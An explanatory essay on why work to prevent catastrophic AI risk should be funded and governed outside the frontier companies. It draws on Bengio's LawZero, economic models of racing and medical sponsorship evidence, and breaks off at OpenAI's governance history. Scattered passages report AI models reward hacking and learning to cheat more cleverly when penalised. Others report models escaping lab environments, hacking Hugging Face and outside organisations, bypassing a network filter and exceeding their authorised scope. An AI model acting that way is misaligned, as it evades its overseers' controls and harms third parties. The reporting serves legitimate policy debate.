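# Reducing catastrophic AI risk outside the AI companies: the case for independent funding and governance

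## What is being called for, and what independence means

On 8 October 2026 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to people who work at the leading AI companies, some of whom he had trained. Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, did some of the foundational work on the neural networks behind today's AI systems. He granted that staff have real reasons to stay, notably that insiders have far more information and resources than the public, but he asked them to leave if safety is their priority. He argued that safety work at the companies is not doing enough to slow a dangerous race, and that it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main aim of releasing the next model. The letter is part of a wider argument that work to prevent catastrophes from advanced AI should be funded and governed independently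 of the companies that profit from building it.

Bengio instead wants AI that is safe by design, built by organisations with no shareholders. To attempt this, he founded LawZero, a nonprofit, in Montreal in 2025. It began on donations and has since won commitments from the governments of Canada and Germany. Its planned system, the Scientist AI, would explain and predict without having goals of its own. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio describes one use as a guardrail that rejects another AI system's proposed action if the Scientist AI estimates that the action is likely to cause harm. He hopes to build safe AI agents on the same foundation later. He told the companies' staff that LawZero and similar organisations are short of time and people.

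### Frontier developers and catastrophic risk

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. Training takes compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres that house them, and the cost of compute limits who can train these models. Less than a decade ago, a university could train a language model on a handful of chips. By 2025, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a frontier model took more than 100,000 chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. Money on that scale comes from investors who expect a return. CBS News' *We're racing towards huge dangers*, an interview with Bengio, noted that Anthropic was the first AI lab to go public.

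Much of what these companies now build consists of agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal by taking actions, such as running code, with little human direction. Agents make misalignment matter more. Misalignment is a gap between what people want an AI system to do and what it actually pursues, and ordinary training can produce it. Speaking to CBS News, Bengio compared this to drivers who are rewarded for arriving early while the police rely on speed detectors. The drivers learn where the detectors are and slow down only there. Paul Christiano, who co-invented one of the standard training methods and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gives a similar account in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026). He says current methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them, and that when developers penalise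 the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two models under test had escaped their lab environment, reached the open internet and hacked another company's internal system (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). The company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's own assessment, the models had used misaligned strategies to solve difficult tasks (summarised in Rai, 2026, *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting*).

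Catastrophic risk means the risk of harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control over AI, or seizure of extreme power with its help. Bengio (2025), in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, sorts it into three categories:

- **Misuse by weak actors.** People who could never have done mass harm alone get the means from an AI system. An early warning came in 2022, when researchers reversed the objective of an AI for designing non-toxic chemicals and it came up with nerve gas and 40,000 other lethal compounds, an episode that Salon's *Why we need a "Manhattan Project" for A.I. safety* (2023) retells.
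- **Concentration of power.** A company or government with the strongest systems uses them to dominate everyone else.
- **Loss of control.** AI systems pursue ends of their own and people can no longer stop them.

Experts disagree most about loss of control. Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can, though this is his own judgement and nobody can measure the probability. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, thinks the danger of an unstoppable takeover is overblown. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) quotes him naming centralised control of AI as the biggest danger, because AI will come to mediate what people read and hear. If he is right, the risk of takeover is a weaker reason for independent safety work, but the risk of centralised control is still a reason for it. His concern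 also counts against some of the remedies, such as a single powerful public laboratory, which would centralise control too.

The distinction between the categories affects what an outside institution needs, because better engineering might reduce loss of control but does little about concentration of power. Bengio accepts this. He told Fortune (2026) in January that even a safe method could do harm "in the wrong hands for political reasons", and gave that as the reason LawZero needs a board to decide whom it works with and how it shares results.

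### Why the companies do so much of the safety work

Safety work covers research, testing and oversight meant to lower catastrophic risk. Much of it happens inside the companies whose models create the risk, mostly for practical reasons. The most capable models are closed to anyone but their developers. Universities can't afford the compute, and they can't match the companies' salaries. Transformer found that the average stipend of a doctoral student in computer science is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. Academic publishing is also slow, which puts off researchers who expect human-level AI within a few years.

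Access to state-of-the-art models may be a weaker reason to work in industry than it seems. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to be in industry to work on these models. Yet some company employees report having little more access than academics do. Bengio told Fortune that OpenAI and Anthropic, for their part, believe they must stay at the frontier to do anything positive with AI.

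### Four respects of independence

Organisations in this debate call themselves "independent" on very different grounds. Here the word means free from the AI companies in four respects.

Whoever *pays* for salaries and compute can end the work by withdrawing the money. Whoever *governs* appoints the leadership, chooses the questions and can dismiss staff. Whoever *grants access to models* determines whether researchers can examine a system against its developer's wishes. Whoever *decides what is published* determines whether an unwelcome finding reaches anyone who could act on it.

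An organisation can be free in one respect and dependent in another, as four typical cases make plain.

| Case | Who pays | Who governs | Who grants access | Who decides what is published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety team | The company | The company | The company | The company |
| Nonprofit paid by a company | The company | Its own board | The company | Its own board, within its contract |
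| Government testing institute | Taxpayers | A government | The companies, where testing is voluntary | The government, within any confidentiality terms |
| Donor-funded lab | Donors | Its own board | The companies, unless it studies open models or its own | Its own board |

A company safety team is dependent in all four respects, however sincere its members are. One former OpenAI employee described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who reviewed research papers before release, mostly to judge how they would look. He added that researchers avoid projects they expect the company to block. This is a single anonymous account. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI publishes with each major launch, put his name to his criticism only as he resigned. In the same week, OpenAI dismissed three of its safety researchers, according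 to Zvi Mowshowitz in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. Whatever its grounds, OpenAI had the power to dismiss them because it employed them.

A nonprofit that depends on an AI developer's money has its own directors and may publish under its own name, but the developer decides whether to renew the funding. If the developer dislikes the findings, it can fund less of the research the next year, so it has no need to suppress them.

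A government testing institute can be free of the AI companies' money and still depend on their consent, and on a foreign government's, for access to models. The UK pays for and runs an AI Security Institute, which the UK government told the UN Security Council in September 2025 has more dedicated researchers than any comparable body. But the most capable models belong mostly to American companies. In the United States, President Trump signed an executive order that made government testing of frontier models voluntary, as Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported. The Trump administration also blocked the transfer of American models to the British institute for a time, and lifted the block only in October 2026, according to TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu*.

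According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero started as a lab with $40 million from philanthropic donors. It controls its own agenda and publications but has no special right of access to anyone else's models. Redwood Research and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that Transformer names, likewise set out to work free of the companies' profit motive. Many of the donors behind such organisations have ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good per dollar. Independence from the companies therefore doesn't rule out influence from donors or governments, which have views of their own.

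Access is the hardest of the four to secure, since the companies can control it in every row of the table. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic raised the problem in a 2024 letter, which Bengio endorsed and which is reprinted in Quartz's *Former OpenAI employees say AI companies pose 'serious risks'*. They wrote that the companies hold substantial private information about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, with weak duties to share some of it with governments and no duty to share any with civil society. Sceptics about catastrophe have reason to object too. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* criticises alarming claims that most people cannot check without trusting the builders.

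### Building, testing and making rules

Calls for outside work also differ in what the outsiders should do. Some people want outsiders to build safer systems, as LawZero does. The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano leads, also belongs in this group because it has a theoretical backup plan in case today's methods of aligning AI fail completely. Builders need compute and talented staff. They can make progress without a frontier developer's cooperation, though someone must eventually adopt what they build.

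Testing the companies' systems is different work. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in the late summer of 2026 to join METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He said he wanted to "work from the outside" so that the public would know about the risks, and Rai reports that he called for independent assessments of whether companies meet minimum safety standards. Outside evaluators can do very little without access, which is the reason for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within a developer and can continuously see its models and records. OpenAI has begun to admit some, though Mowshowitz describes them in *AI #195* as only "somewhat embedded".

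Setting and enforcing rules requires legal authority, which neither a nonprofit nor a donor can supply. In October 2026 Bengio and Hinton joined 400 scientists in asking for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks. The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight* reports that the body would also keep a registry of serious security incidents and eventually make it public. The signatories called the companies' voluntary commitments insufficient. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, replied that the EU's AI Act already covers the risk from rogue systems. Canada has pressed for a "global technology stability board", modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system and makes recommendations. A board that could only make recommendations would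 have less power than one that could enforce rules. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, called the need urgent in December, but according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026), he did not confirm that the board would exist.

One of these tasks can succeed while another fails. An institute can test AI well without producing a safer way to train it, and a laboratory that finds a safer way cannot require Google to use it.

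### Who is making the call

Bengio came to this position in steps. By his own account, he had played down the risks until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. In 2023 he turned his research towards safety and proposed a network of publicly funded laboratories. He launched LawZero in June 2025. United Nations records show that he briefed the Security Council that September and warned that AI could surpass people at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years. In October 2025 he signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is strong public support and scientific consensus that it can be developed safely. Beside his signature he wrote that the public needs "a much stronger say", as quoted in BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call*. His letter of October 2026 kept those aims, but he no longer expected enough regulation in time, so he appealed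 instead to the people the companies cannot build AI without.

Many insiders share his worry but not his conclusion. Gold reported that in July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's founders. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has called for an international standards body. Both proposals would add an outside authority but leave the researchers at the companies. The writer Scott Alexander objects that urging people to quit damages the fallback if no global pause comes, which is to have safety-minded companies. Mowshowitz summarises and disputes this argument in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*.

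Craig Scott, who co-runs the publication Pledge for Canada, called for a response on the scale of the Manhattan Project at a policy summit in Ottawa on 24 November 2026. He gave his reasons on 4 December in *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks* (Scott, 2026). He argues that public distrust of AI is rational because commercial expansion, military competition and American hostility to regulation have made AI "a run-away train". He also cites an anonymous senior figure at a large technology company who says that firms are sidelining their product-safety managers. Bengio's appeal to staff fits Scott's case as a way to buy time for safe-by-design AI and for regulation to catch up.

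The Manhattan Project comparison predates Scott's use of it. In May 2023 the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* used it, and three days later a sociologist writing in Salon asked governments to fund an international "San Francisco Project" to solve the technical problem of building safe AI. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* points out that a US congressional commission used the same comparison for the opposite purpose, recommending a Manhattan Project-like programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI. The comparison conveys scale and urgency clearly enough, but it is a poor model of independence because the bomb project was secret, answered to a government at war, and gave its scientists no say over publication.

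### Who should pay, and who should govern

The US government both funded and governed the development of the atomic bomb. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* makes this the central contrast with AI, which private companies started, funded and carried out without public oversight. But one body can fund work that another governs, and a good argument about funding or governance often fails when applied to the other.

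A government could pay for more safety work by giving Anthropic's safety team a large grant, but Anthropic would still choose the projects and approve the papers. Or a government could tax frontier developers and give the money to a laboratory that someone else governs. Scott's appeal to scale mainly supports more spending. The employees' 2024 letter hardly mentions money; the employees doubted that any special corporate governance structure could overcome the companies' financial incentives to avoid oversight. Bengio has to argue for both more spending and independent governance, since he is asking for public funds and for an institution that answers to no shareholders.

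The claim that the public should pay for more safety work requires evidence that the companies, left to themselves, do less of it than the public would want. The claim that the work must be governed outside the companies requires evidence that company control changes what researchers study, test or publish, and that an outside institution would do better.

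## Why companies may do too little safety work, or the wrong kind

A company that causes a catastrophe can lose no more than it owns, and everyone else bears the rest. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. Bengio's *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* likens AI risk to climate damage from fossil fuels and the side effects of thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects. Companies took those risks because they could profit while other people bore the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence survey chaired by Bengio, adds that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

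Bengio also argues that commercial interest affects which safety work a company does and what it tells others about the results, and a bigger safety budget alone may not change either.

### How much a firm would spend

A small model gives a sense of how large the shortage could be. Suppose a firm spends s billion dollars on safety work. With no spending, the probability of an accident is p₀. Each further billion removes the same fraction of the risk that remains, so the probability falls to p₀·e^(−ks), where k measures how well the money works. If an accident would cost the firm L billion dollars, its expected total cost is

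s + p₀·e^(−ks)·L

The firm does best to keep spending until the last dollar saves exactly one dollar of expected loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 = k·p₀·L·e^(−ks), and therefore

s = ln(k·p₀·L)/k

If p₀ = 0.1 and k = 1, each billion dollars spent on safety cuts the remaining risk by 63%. A firm that stands to lose $100 billion in an accident (L = 100) minimizes its own expected costs by spending $2.3 billion, which leaves a 1% risk. If the same accident would cost society $10 trillion (L = 10,000), the best spending for society is $6.9 billion, which leaves a 0.01% risk. By spending $4.6 billion less than that, the firm adds $99 billion to society's expected losses.

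The shortfall equals ln(10,000/100)/k, which does not depend on p₀. So Christiano and LeCun could disagree about the chance of an AI disaster and still agree on how much more a firm ought to spend. This holds only if p₀ is high enough. With these numbers, a firm that puts p₀ below 1% spends nothing, and below 0.01% society has no reason to spend either.

The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured k. The shape of the curve matters more than any single number. It assumes that each extra dollar cuts the remaining risk by the same proportion, which is why a loss ten times as large justifies only another $2.3 billion in spending. If researchers don't yet know how to make a very capable system safe at any price, they may need time more than money.

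A firm's losses can also go beyond damages awarded in court. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that a company that releases a risky model could lose its users' trust, and that this might outweigh the short-term pressure to hurry. The report also said that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking, so its case rested on economic principles and evidence from other industries.

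### What competition adds

Safety work takes time, and a rival can use that time to win customers. Suppose each $1 billion spent on safety also costs the firm $4 billion in expected business. Safety then costs the firm five times as much, and the best amount for the firm to spend falls to ln(k·p₀·L/5)/k. The lost business isn't a cost to society, since another firm gains it, although delay can harm society if it holds back useful products.

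| Who decides | Loss counted | Cost of $1bn of safety work | Best spending | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A firm without rivals | $100bn | $1bn | $2.3bn | 1% |
| A firm in a race | $100bn | $5bn | $0.7bn | 5% |
| Society | $10tn | $1bn | $6.9bn | 0.01% |

If three firms each leave a 5% risk, and their accidents are independent, the chance of at least one accident is about 14%.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that each decide how much of their compute to devote to making models more capable. A lab that arrives early has better odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins all three. Slowing down gives safety researchers longer to learn before each new level of capability. Gan calculates how much a month of delay must lower the cumulative hazard, a running total of the danger, before a lab will accept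 it. The threshold is 0.25% under a rule that applies to all three labs and 8.3% for a lab that is racing the others. Of those 8.3 points, ordinary impatience explains 0.25, each lab's disregard for the danger it imposes on the other two explains 0.5, and the contest for the prize explains the remaining 7.5.

In Gan's calibration, the racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. A common rule would stretch this to 69 months and cut the probability to 6%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so they are assumptions, not evidence of how dangerous AI is. On the slower path, the labs put 0.06% of their compute into capability research, which is close to a halt. If the common rule can delay arrival by at most a year, the probability falls only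 to 47%.

Gan's comparison of causes is more useful. Making each lab fully count the hazard its own research adds would lower the probability from 75% to 33%. Removing the reward for speed would lower it to 12%. Gan counts only the labs' own losses, so the common rule is what three self-interested labs would choose if they could bind one another. That may explain why Anthropic's head Dario Amodei and several of his rivals called for slower development in September 2026. A lab that slows down alone achieves much less, because its rivals slow down only partly.

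In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) also writes that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, and that companies which agreed to restrain themselves together would risk antitrust liability. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some experimental support for the effect of competition. In a two-player game, people chose between safe and unsafe development. The researchers tested whether people respond to the level of risk, their own taste for risk or their position in the race, and found that falling behind drove players to the unsafe choice. The game is far simpler than the decisions a company's board faces, but a company that is behind has the same temptation.

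Competition doesn't always lead firms to race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. Danger arises only when the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. Of the two simple strategies the paper compares, racing and mutual restraint, only racing is stable when the risk is low. At intermediate risk, either can be stable. When the risk is high, only restraint is stable, because each firm would rather wait than risk losing all its future profits.

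That restraint depends on how well the firms can observe each other. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can hide new capabilities until it deploys them, because it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) describes a related problem in which disaster risk is high relative to profits and each firm wants to stop only if the other stops. If they cannot observe each other well, each holds out for the other to stop first. So outsiders have a reason to inspect frontier developers even if every company wants to slow down.

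### Subsidy, liability and regulation

Economists have standard remedies for this kind of shortage, and none requires a new research institution. A government can subsidise the work, make firms pay for the harm they cause, or order them to meet a standard. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes product liability law and safety regulation as ways to correct such market failures. It gives the example of a company that would prefer to build facial recognition that nobody can misuse, but may not find the safeguards worth their cost if no regulation prevents misuse and the company is not liable for it.

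Each remedy has its own difficulty in the spending model. A subsidy has to be very large, because the firm counts only one hundredth of society's loss. It will choose to spend $6.9 billion only if the government pays 99% of the bill.

Liability also fails, because even if a court could order the firm to pay the full $10 trillion, the firm would lose only the $100 billion it has. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports strong evidence of this effect in cases of environmental damage, and examines compulsory insurance as a remedy. Annual premiums based on the risk would make the firm pay for expected losses in advance. The law has to require this insurance, because a firm gains nothing by insuring against claims it could never pay. Insurance seems more feasible for a $200 billion accident than for a catastrophe that would also bankrupt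 the insurer.

Regulation could require the risk to stay below 0.01%, if anyone could measure it. A rule on spending is easier to check, but firms can partly undo it. In Gan's model, a rule makes every lab put 25% of its compute into safety, up from 5%. The racing labs respond by raising the share of compute they put into capability research from 50% to 75%, and the probability of catastrophe still falls from 75% to 53.6%. Gan expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, to run into the same difficulty. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed and no penalties.

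Better safety methods would also lead companies to speed up, which would cancel part of the benefit. In Gan's calibration, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the labs kept their speed, but because they speed up, it falls only to 66%. Across the cases Gan tries, the faster race cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain. An outside laboratory such as LawZero should expect a similar loss if it gives its methods to companies that are still racing, though most of the benefit would remain.

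All of these remedies can work with company researchers doing the research. The formula includes the amount of money and k, a measure of how well the money works, but not who employs the researchers. If closer access to the models makes company researchers more productive, k is higher inside the company, and a government that cares only about the quantity of safety work should send its money there. But under the 99% subsidy, taxpayers would fund nearly all of the work and might reasonably ask why the firm should choose the projects. Answering them requires evidence about how firms choose.

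### Safety work that sells

Competition helps with some kinds of safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses. In the paper's example, the businesses are travel agencies, and the danger is that a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. This would damage the agency's reputation, so the agency has a reason to pay for additional safety training. It also has a reason to pay more than would maximise the agencies' joint profit, because the lower costs from a safer model help it take business from the others. But the supplier may invest too little, because its fees don't capture the full value of a safer model.

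The labs Gan describes also compete for customers, but competition makes them less safe. The difference is who an accident affects and how soon. A travel agency's customers complain within days, but a catastrophe may give a firm no earlier complaints to learn from. Tsoy leaves catastrophic risk out of his model. So commercial pressure probably steers safety budgets towards faults that customers notice, such as toxic answers and bad advice, and away from dangers like loss of control. A company could therefore spend heavily on safety and still neglect the work that matters most for preventing catastrophe.

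Bengio (2023) argues in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* that an AI that cannot act autonomously is safer but has far fewer commercial uses, and that a company that wants to dominate its market has to pursue as many sources of revenue as it can. A research grant would not change that incentive. A subsidy would have to replace the revenue a company would lose by giving up agents for a system that only answers questions. This is a stronger reason for a separate institution than the shortage of safety spending, because an organisation with no shareholders has no such revenue to protect.

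A weakness of this example is that companies that sell agents might badly want the guardrail Bengio hopes to build, since customers will pay more for agents they can trust. Commercial interest is an obstacle to replacing agents with something safer, but much less of an obstacle to research that makes agents safe enough to sell.

Bengio also expects a for-profit lab to keep important discoveries from its competitors, which slows collective progress on defences against rogue AI. Gan finds a related effect for capability research. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. In practice, releases come late and also reach foreign rivals. Bengio wants the labs working on defences to share their work with one another but keep much of it from the public, because a malicious user could study it. His aim is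 to have people who don't profit from secrecy decide what stays secret.

### What medicine shows about sponsors

It is hard to observe how companies' interests shape AI safety research, but medicine has a long record of companies paying for studies of their own products. In 2017 Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, updated its study *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, which gathered 75 papers that each compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

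The review reports its findings as risk ratios. A ratio of 1.27 means that something happened 27% more often in industry-sponsored studies.

| Outcome | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Papers | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy results favour the sponsor | 1.27 (1.17–1.37) | 25 | Moderate |
| Conclusions favour the sponsor | 1.34 (1.19–1.51) | 29 | Low |
| Harms results favour the sponsor | 1.37 (0.64–2.93) | 4 | Very low |
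| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 (0.70–0.98) | 6 | Not graded in the summary |

The row on harms is the closest to safety research, but its evidence is the weakest. The interval runs from well below 1 to almost 3, so the evidence is compatible with a large bias or with none. The findings on efficacy are firmer. Industry studies were no less rigorous by the usual checks, and they did better on blinding, which means hiding from participants or staff who gets which treatment. The reviewers concluded that standard checks of study quality miss whatever biases the results. *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?*, a review of nutrition research, likewise found that differences in method did not sufficiently explain why industry-linked studies reached such different conclusions.

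This kind of comparison cannot prove that sponsorship causes the favourable results, because companies may be funding trials of better drugs. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) addresses this problem by comparing trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against each other but had different sponsors. Wyeth, the maker of the antidepressant Effexor, was the sole funder of fourteen trials comparing it with Prozac, and Effexor did better in twelve of them. It did better in one of the three trials with other funding. Across the full dataset, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its maker sponsored the trial.

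Oostrom found that most of this effect came from selective publication. Trials whose results favored the sponsor's drug were more likely to be published, and when she added unpublished trials to the data, much of the difference disappeared. The effect was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials before starting them. She found little sign that sponsors rig the design, since trials with different sponsors had similar patients, doses and lengths.

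Oostrom shows that honest trials can add up to a misleading literature when the sponsor has a stake in what gets published, which is a reason to take the decision to publish away from the company. But registration reduced this bias even though drug companies kept paying for trials, which weakens the case for independence. An AI counterpart would be a public register in which developers record each safety test before they know the result. This would address publication bias while letting safety researchers stay at the companies.

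Partial independence may also help a little. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. Even 80% is high, and highly cited trials tend to be successful, so funding alone can't explain the gap.

AI safety research also differs from a drug trial in what the company hopes to find. A drug company wants its trial to show that the product works, whereas a developer's safety team is supposed to find faults, and the company benefits from learning about them early, at least in private. The medical evidence on publication applies best here, since a developer may be glad to know about a fault and still prefer that nobody else did. Auditing raises a similar difficulty because the company often pays its auditor.

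### Industry influence on AI research

The evidence from AI itself is more limited. Gnewuch (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. Industry funded a growing number of these papers, and the funded papers became more influential, as measured by citations. They were also more insular than papers without such funding and relied more on recent work. Gnewuch asks whether large technology companies control which topics researchers pursue. The data can't show whether they do, because companies may fund topics that are already popular as well as make topics popular. The data also end in 2022 and cover AI research in general, without examining safety separately.

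Personal ties may matter as much as grants. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reproduces an earlier finding that the large majority of academic computer scientists had taken money from large technology companies or worked for them. It also criticises a well-known 2024 paper that urged governments to base AI policy on scientific evidence. Five of that paper's seventeen authors, including Meta's vice president of AI research and founders of several AI companies, had for-profit affiliations that it did not disclose. A conflict of interest doesn't make an argument wrong, but demanding more evidence before regulating can delay regulation, and companies hold most of the evidence.

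Good safety research inside a company may also fail to influence its decisions. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) takes its central idea from studies of NASA, where people came to treat each breach of a safety standard as normal because the last one had ended well. By the same reasoning, each AI release that passes without catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards at the next. Safety teams, product teams and executives have different information and incentives, so a researcher's warning may never reach the person who decides on a launch. The paper's evidence is mainly the public departures of safety researchers who said that their companies put products first. These researchers are a skewed sample, because those who won their arguments had less reason to say so publicly.

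None of these studies compares company and independent tests of the same AI model, which would be the equivalent of Oostrom's work on antidepressants. The former OpenAI employee who spoke to Transformer described such distortion at first hand, but he was one anonymous source. The claim that company control distorts safety research is plausible and fits what happens in medicine, but the size of any distortion in AI is unknown.

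### The companies' own record in 2026

Frontier developers can point to costly decisions that would be surprising if they cared only about profit. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it reported in *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

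OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training bypassed a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. It stopped that run and announced a pause in all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

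The pauses in training fit the spending model reasonably well. The attack on Hugging Face had an identifiable victim and made headlines, so some of the harm fell on OpenAI, and firms respond to harm that affects them. The shelved release is better evidence in the companies' favor, because OpenAI gave up a product because of an internal test, before the public had used it. That decision also fits Fudenberg and Koh's result that firms will hold back once they think the danger to themselves is high enough.

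Companies publish unflattering findings too. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). In August, OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face attack, and METR published an independent investigation which found that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had taken part. Companies also share safety methods. Tsoy's examples of standard techniques for making models safer include work published by researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. These publications are evidence against the claim that companies suppress everything that embarrasses them. But they can't show what companies left out, and Oostrom found most of the bias in medicine by adding unpublished trials. Benton warns that a company could lose control of its systems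 without the public knowing.

The main reply to the companies is that they made all of these choices alone. OpenAI ran the test that GPT-6.1 Astra failed and decided what counted as failure. It has said it will resume training when it is confident that it has additional safeguards, which it will also judge for itself. OpenAI relied on its own judgement in releasing the earlier GPT-6 Astra too. On 1 September 2026 it named that model its first to reach the "Critical" level of cyber risk, and two days later it began releasing the model with its hacking abilities restricted. That may have been the right decision, but the public has to trust OpenAI that it was.

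Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous models, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate, but a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped the pledge. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to what the model of a race predicts, since safety puts a firm at the greatest disadvantage when its rivals are near.

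Anthropic has a serious defence. If one lab's restraint achieves little, as Gan finds, a company that pauses alone gives up its position for a small gain in safety. And Anthropic did pause some of its training that summer without the pledge. But the defence supports Bengio's point about incentives, because it implies that even a company with strong safety concerns will hold back only as far as its competitors allow. The management that made the promise was also able to withdraw it, so binding a company requires someone outside its management with the power to enforce the promise. OpenAI's founders once relied on a nonprofit structure for that, and the company has since changed its legal form.

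## What happened to AI labs founded to resist profit

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity with no owners. By May 2026 it was a company worth $852 billion, and the charity was one of its shareholders, though one with special powers. OpenAI kept its founding purpose throughout this change, under a charter that put the mission first. But it needed more compute than donors would pay for, so it sold claims on its future profits. This gave its investors and staff a stake to protect, and when the board acted against their interests in 2023, they forced it to back down within a week.

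### How OpenAI acquired investors

In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a nonprofit research company "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Co-founder Elon Musk contributed $38 million in the first years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026). That could pay for researchers, but the most impressive AI systems were being built with more and more compute. In March 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced that it would have to invest billions of dollars in the coming years and knew of no existing legal structure that would let it raise the money and still serve its mission.

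It therefore created OpenAI LP, a for-profit subsidiary that it called a "capped-profit" company. Investors and staff could earn up to a fixed multiple of what they had put in, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. The multiple for the first investors was 100, so someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a post on how the cap worked, quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying the multiple was in "single digits" by 2021.

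The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in it, and those directors could not vote on matters where the investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that OpenAI's charter came first, even if this cost them some or all of their stake.

These were serious protections, but while the cap limited how much investors could take, it had little effect on what they wanted in the meantime. An investor who has made five times their money under a cap of 100 times wants growth as much as an ordinary shareholder does. As the investor gets closer to the cap, they have more to gain from abolishing it.

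### The board dismisses Sam Altman

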